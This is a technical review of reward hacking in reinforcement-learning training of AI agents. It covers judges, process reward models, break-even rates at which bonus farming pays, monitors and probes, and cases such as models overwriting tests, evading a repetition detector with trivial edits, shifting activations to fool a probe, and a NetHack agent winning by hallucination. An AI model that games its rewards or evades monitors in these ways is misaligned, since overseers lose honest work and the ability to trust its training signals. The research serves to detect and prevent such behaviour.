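Fooling the judge in a failed attempt can raise a step from −1.2 to −0.8, but never to the level of an unflagged step in a successful attempt. If the agent reruns a test to fool the judge and a rule catches the rerun, the step stays at −1.

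The system uses these detailed rewards only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed. Otherwise, the mix of successes and failures already provides a good comparison, so every step receives only the outcome reward. The system also compares each step with steps from the same stage of other attempts, so it doesn't compare an early file search with a final test.

The larger of the two trained models scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The trained models beat the models they started from by an average of 9.89% across three benchmarks. These scores reflect the planning system and all the rewards together, so they don't show how much the penalties contributed.

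The rules also cover only behaviour that someone thought to list. An agent could evade a rule against exact repeats by adding a harmless space or comment to a repeated command. Cheng and colleagues' model got around their repetition detector in a similar way. A rule that compares the files before and after each test would be harder to evade, because it would show whether the agent had changed anything.

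### How these checkers differ from EAGER's

EAGER's checker takes the whole trajectory so far as input but answers a narrow question about the instruction. The table compares it with the checkers in this section.

| Checker | What it judges | Where its judgement comes from | What it can do instead of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER | the trajectory so far, for each hidden word | successful trajectories, plus mismatched questions | answer "no_answer" |
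| Gao and colleagues | the latest step, given earlier ones | whether any of eight continuations succeeds | give a low score |
| Cheng and colleagues | the latest step, given earlier ones | human labels for each step | give a low score |
| Rahman and colleagues | every step of a finished solution, then the whole | majority votes over 16 machine judgements | mark a step or solution incorrect |
| Proof-of-Use | each set of search results, then the answer | the agent's own statements and a general language model | declare results unhelpful |
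| FaithEyes | each image from a tool | position of the call in example trajectories | reject the image |
| Cliff | a finished solution, up to its first mistake | a general language model with a verified solution | fall back on the outcome reward |
| Lean4AgenticRL | each stage and each command | code, fixed rules and a language-model judge | mark a stage as failed or flag a command |

When a checker judges an attempt affects what it can catch. EAGER's checker and the process reward models of Gao and of Cheng judge unfinished work, so they can misjudge an attempt that starts well. Cliff and Lean4AgenticRL wait until the attempt is over. Waiting would be a problem in BabyAI, where an agent that rarely succeeds needs guidance along the way. It is less of a problem for a language model, because the training algorithm updates the model only after the attempt and can still assign a different reward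 to each part of the text.

A process reward model has to score even a step like "Thank you.", which contains no reasoning to evaluate. EAGER's checker can instead refuse to answer because the question doesn't apply, which is different from giving a low score. Cliff's fallback comes closest to this, but a known answer triggers it rather than the teacher's own doubt. Telling a general language model to abstain may not be enough, because models trained for reasoning did poorly on Kirichenko and colleagues' unanswerable questions.

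Developers could train a process reward model to refuse the way Carta and colleagues trained theirs, by pairing correct solutions with the wrong problems. This would give it many examples of sound reasoning that doesn't address the question, which is what Rahman and colleagues' model produced when it appended a different problem. Developers could also add polite replies, empty responses and correct solutions padded with repeated steps. In the padded solutions, the original steps would keep their scores, and the repeats would get "no_answer" and earn nothing.

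## Checking during training that the gate still holds

Training examples like these cover only the tricks the checker's designer thought of. As the agent learns, it produces new behaviour, some of which may earn a bonus it doesn't deserve. Designers therefore need to keep measuring the checker throughout the agent's training and plan what to do if it starts to fail.

### Why accuracy before training is not enough

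A test set measures how often a checker errs on a fixed collection of trajectories, but training keeps changing the trajectories the checker has to judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward model learns from a finite set of examples and has to extrapolate more as the policy moves away from them. Training also makes the checker's mistakes more frequent. If the checker wrongly approves one trajectory in a thousand, the learning algorithm makes that trajectory more likely, so the mistake soon occurs more often.

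*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, notes that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study it cites, as the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers rejected by a checker without an answer key fell from 68% to 17%.

Random mistakes do limited harm. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training still improves accuracy as long as a yes-or-no checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the agent can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained a language model on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that made one kind of mistake at a time:

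| Wrong answers the verifier approves | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| A random half | 87.4% |
| Any within 10% of the right answer | 54.3% |
| Any containing a chosen word | 54.3% or 2.0%, depending on the word |

In another test, the verifier approved near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that approved both kinds, but training went worse, probably because its reward pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates. A single error rate measured before training would have ranked the two verifiers in the wrong order. EAGER's accuracy threshold of about 0.56 has the same weakness, because the accuracy is averaged over all the test questions.

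### When farming pays

How much false acceptance a designer can tolerate depends on what the agent could earn honestly. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a success is worth 1 and an approved bonus in a failed episode is worth 0.3, with neutralisation taking the bonuses back after a success. An agent that plays honestly succeeds in 2% of episodes and earns an approved bonus in another 5%. Its average reward is

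0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.035

An agent that farms the bonus never succeeds at the task, but it earns 0.3 whenever the checker approves. If the checker wrongly approves a fraction f of its trajectories, the agent earns 0.3f on average, which exceeds 0.035 once f passes about 12%.

If honest play succeeds half the time, it earns at least 0.5 per episode. Farming earns at most 0.3, even if the checker approves everything, so honest play earns more at any false acceptance rate.

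More generally, farming pays when

f > q + p/b

where p is the honest success rate, q is the share of honest episodes that fail but earn a bonus, and b is the size of the bonus relative to a success. The table shows the break-even value of f with q fixed at 5%.

| Honest success rate | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 12% |
| 5% | 55% | 22% |
| 10% | never pays | 38% |
| 25% | never pays | 88% |
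| 50% | never pays | never pays |

The checker therefore has to be most reliable early in training, which is also when it has seen the least of the agent's behaviour.

Designers should measure f, the false acceptance rate in this formula, separately for each kind of meaningless trajectory and compare the highest rate with the break-even value. The average over a test set can be low even if the checker always approves one kind. For example, if a test set has fifty kinds in equal numbers, a checker that always rejects 49 of them and always approves the other has an average false acceptance rate of 2%, well below the 12% limit. But an agent that discovers the approved kind earns 0.3 in every episode.

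The calculation shows whether farming would increase the agent's reward, but the agent may not discover it even if it would. In one version of the arithmetic experiment, the verifier approved wrong answers containing the more harmful word half the time. The models began with an accuracy of about 20%, so using the word would have increased their reward at first, but they did not learn to exploit it. When the verifier approved such answers 80% of the time, training slowed substantially, and at 100% it collapsed.

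### What to record

Four measurements are cheap enough to take throughout training. Each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| What to record | Possible sign of farming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bonuses paid in failed episodes | stays high after the agent starts to succeed | early in training, nearly every episode fails |
| Average bonus and success rate | bonus rises while success stays flat | the agent is getting closer but hasn't finished yet |
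| Repeated actions | become more common as the bonus rises | the agent is searching for something |
| A second judge's verdict on approved trajectories | it rejects a growing share | the second judge is the one making mistakes |

A rising bonus with flat success is the hardest sign to interpret, because it also occurs for a while when the bonus is working well. It is stronger evidence of farming when another sign appears at the same time.

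*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a combination of this kind to date the start of hacking. In its experiments, one language model scores each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Another adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detects a chosen superficial feature, such as certain words. The paper dates the start of hacking to the first step where two measurements both pass set thresholds: the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature.

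In six of the eight runs, the model began exploiting a feature between step 68 and step 478. On each dataset, it exploited a feature sooner if that feature had tended to occur in good responses during the first 60 steps. A designer who stopped checking after a few hundred steps would have missed some of the failures.

In ordinary training nobody knows which part of the reward is undeserved. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent that looks for hacking using only the training logs, without the separate scores. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the model might be exploiting, and searches for the step where that behaviour began to rise sharply. The best version came within 16 steps of the true start in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. Designers should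 therefore keep samples from early in training, because a pattern that looks normal in any one response may stand out when compared with older ones.

### One judge against a panel of three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training judge disagreed with other judges throughout training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weaker training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different companies judged the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

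Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly approved since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. This share measures how much of what the model has just learned is spurious.

| Subject and training judge | Wrong approvals before training, as a share of all verdicts | New approvals that the panel rejects |
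|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weaker judge | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weaker judge | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, stronger judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, stronger judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns measure different things, so the jump from 10.3% to 39% doesn't mean the judge suddenly got worse. Its mistakes are concentrated among new approvals, because training has just pushed the model towards whatever the judge approves. The upward trend within a run is better evidence that the model was learning to exploit the weaker judge. With that judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

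Each combination had only one training run, although the medical result with the weaker judge was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Running three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs only the model being trained. They show the model the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weaker judge, the panel's score peaked midway through training, so the researchers could have used the gap to decide when to stop.

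Medical training with the stronger judge still made responses worse in ways the rubrics barely measured. The panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things, and very little was for avoiding errors or padding. A second judge should therefore sometimes assess the whole response without the rubric, to catch problems the rubric leaves out.

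### Penalising or discarding flagged trajectories

Designers can also add a monitor that flags suspicious trajectories during training. They must then either subtract a penalty from a flagged trajectory's reward or discard the trajectory so that the agent learns nothing from it.

In the invented example, honest play averaged 0.035. Suppose the agent has found a meaningless trajectory that the checker always approves, and the monitor flags it 80% of the time. If the designer only withholds the bonus from flagged trajectories, farming averages 0.06, which is still more than honest play. Subtracting a further 0.05 from each flagged trajectory lowers the average to 0.02, which is less than honest play. If the designer discards the flagged trajectories instead, the remaining fifth still earn the full 0.3, and the agent learns to farm from each of them.

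In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared both options on programming problems. Their 4-billion-parameter model could pass a problem's tests by replacing them with its own. As monitors, they tried a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They ran every configuration with ten different seeds, which matters because results vary between runs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also notes.

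They also simulated monitors of known accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The model could learn to exploit the real monitors' blind spots, but random errors had no pattern for it to learn. Four language-model judges that scored about the same before training also held up differently during it. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the most robust judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the judge used in most of the experiments.

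Larger penalties suppressed cheating better but gave the model a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. With a penalty half as large as the reward for a correct program, the model still learned to cheat. When the penalty was twice that reward and scaled to the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with the model writing only incorrect programs that kept the score low.

Under penalties, the model shifted its internal activations so that the probe no longer recognised cheating. Discarding prevented this shift, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With the language-model judge, discarding had no advantage. Wong and colleagues recommend it only for probes.

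*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested penalties on a model that had already learned to cheat from its example solutions. Every remedy it tested brought cheating below 20%, but only two preserved the model's performance on the real task: penalising detected cheating, and removing the bad examples before training began.

Wong and colleagues also found that, without a monitor, all runs learned to cheat on problems the model could initially solve 20% of the time, but only 60% did on easier problems it could initially solve 49% of the time. This fits the idea that honest success protects against farming, although cheating here earned the full reward and so would have increased the model's reward on both sets. They also found that a second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell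 by 30% to 34%. Growing disagreement between judges is therefore informative, but agreement does not prove that the bonuses are deserved.

### A hack that counted as success

These checks rely on the task reward, which is sometimes unreliable. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. A language model compared pairs of the game's text messages, and a reward model trained on its preferences gave a bonus for promising events such as opening a door. The bonus was partly protected against farming because it shrank each time a message recurred in an episode and dropped to zero below a threshold.

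In one task, the agent received a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the bonus and the task reward together, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, yet it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then looked to the agent like characters from elsewhere in the game. If it survived without attacking one of them, that monster might eventually look like the oracle, and the environment would record a success.

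An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. The bonus generally encouraged sensible play, but the agent also learned from it to survive long enough to exploit a flaw in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the language model's instructions without really changing their meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

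Comparing the bonus with the success rate would probably have raised no alarm here, because the success rate was rising too. Neutralisation and an outcome gate would also have treated these episodes as successes. The trick can be detected by checking the agent's depth in the dungeon, because an agent that has really found the oracle must be deep inside. Designers should look at some successful trajectories as well as failed ones, and record conditions that any real success must meet.

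### Choosing a response

A hard rule is the best response when the designer can say exactly what went wrong. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version of their NetHack task that counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still performed well, though it succeeded less often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested language-model agents on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as a file that contained the answers. Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploitation by 87.7% without lowering task success. However, those agents were not training on the tasks, and an agent in training has far longer to find a way around a rule. A new rule should only ever reduce the reward, like the symbolic rules for software agents.

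Retraining the checker makes more sense when the failures are varied or hard to describe. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model didn't learn to cheat in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with new seeds, but in those runs the model began shifting its activations to evade it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose developers retrained it on known ways of fooling it. This prevented every collapse they had seen, but a new search found inputs that still fooled retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. One round of retraining is therefore unlikely to be enough. ELLA's guarantee holds for any checker, so retraining doesn't invalidate it.

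If an exact check is impractical to run at every step, running it occasionally can still help. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, running the true verifier on every tenth step let models recover from errors that would otherwise have left them on a plateau. Preventing a collapse required running it on every second step. Another option is to build the reward from several judges and use their disagreement as part of the training signal, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

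Shrinking the bonus is quick but may not be enough. In the invented example, cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the break-even false acceptance rate from 12% to 25%. To make farming unprofitable even if the checker approved everything, the designer would have to cut the bonus to about 0.02. With GRPO, a small bonus can also have nearly the same effect as a large one. Wang and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, and in one setting the exploited feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses regardless of the bonus size.

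Ending the bonus is the surest way to stop farming, and it does little harm once the agent succeeds regularly. In the example with a bonus of 0.3, farming can't earn more reward than honest play once honest play succeeds more than about 28.5% of the time, and by then the task reward should be enough to guide the agent. Ending the bonus earlier can leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from, as happened when a novelty bonus faded out in Montezuma's Revenge.

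None of these responses removes habits the agent has already learned. If genuine successes have become rare, the designer may do better to go back to a policy saved before the warning signs appeared, fix the reward, and resume training.
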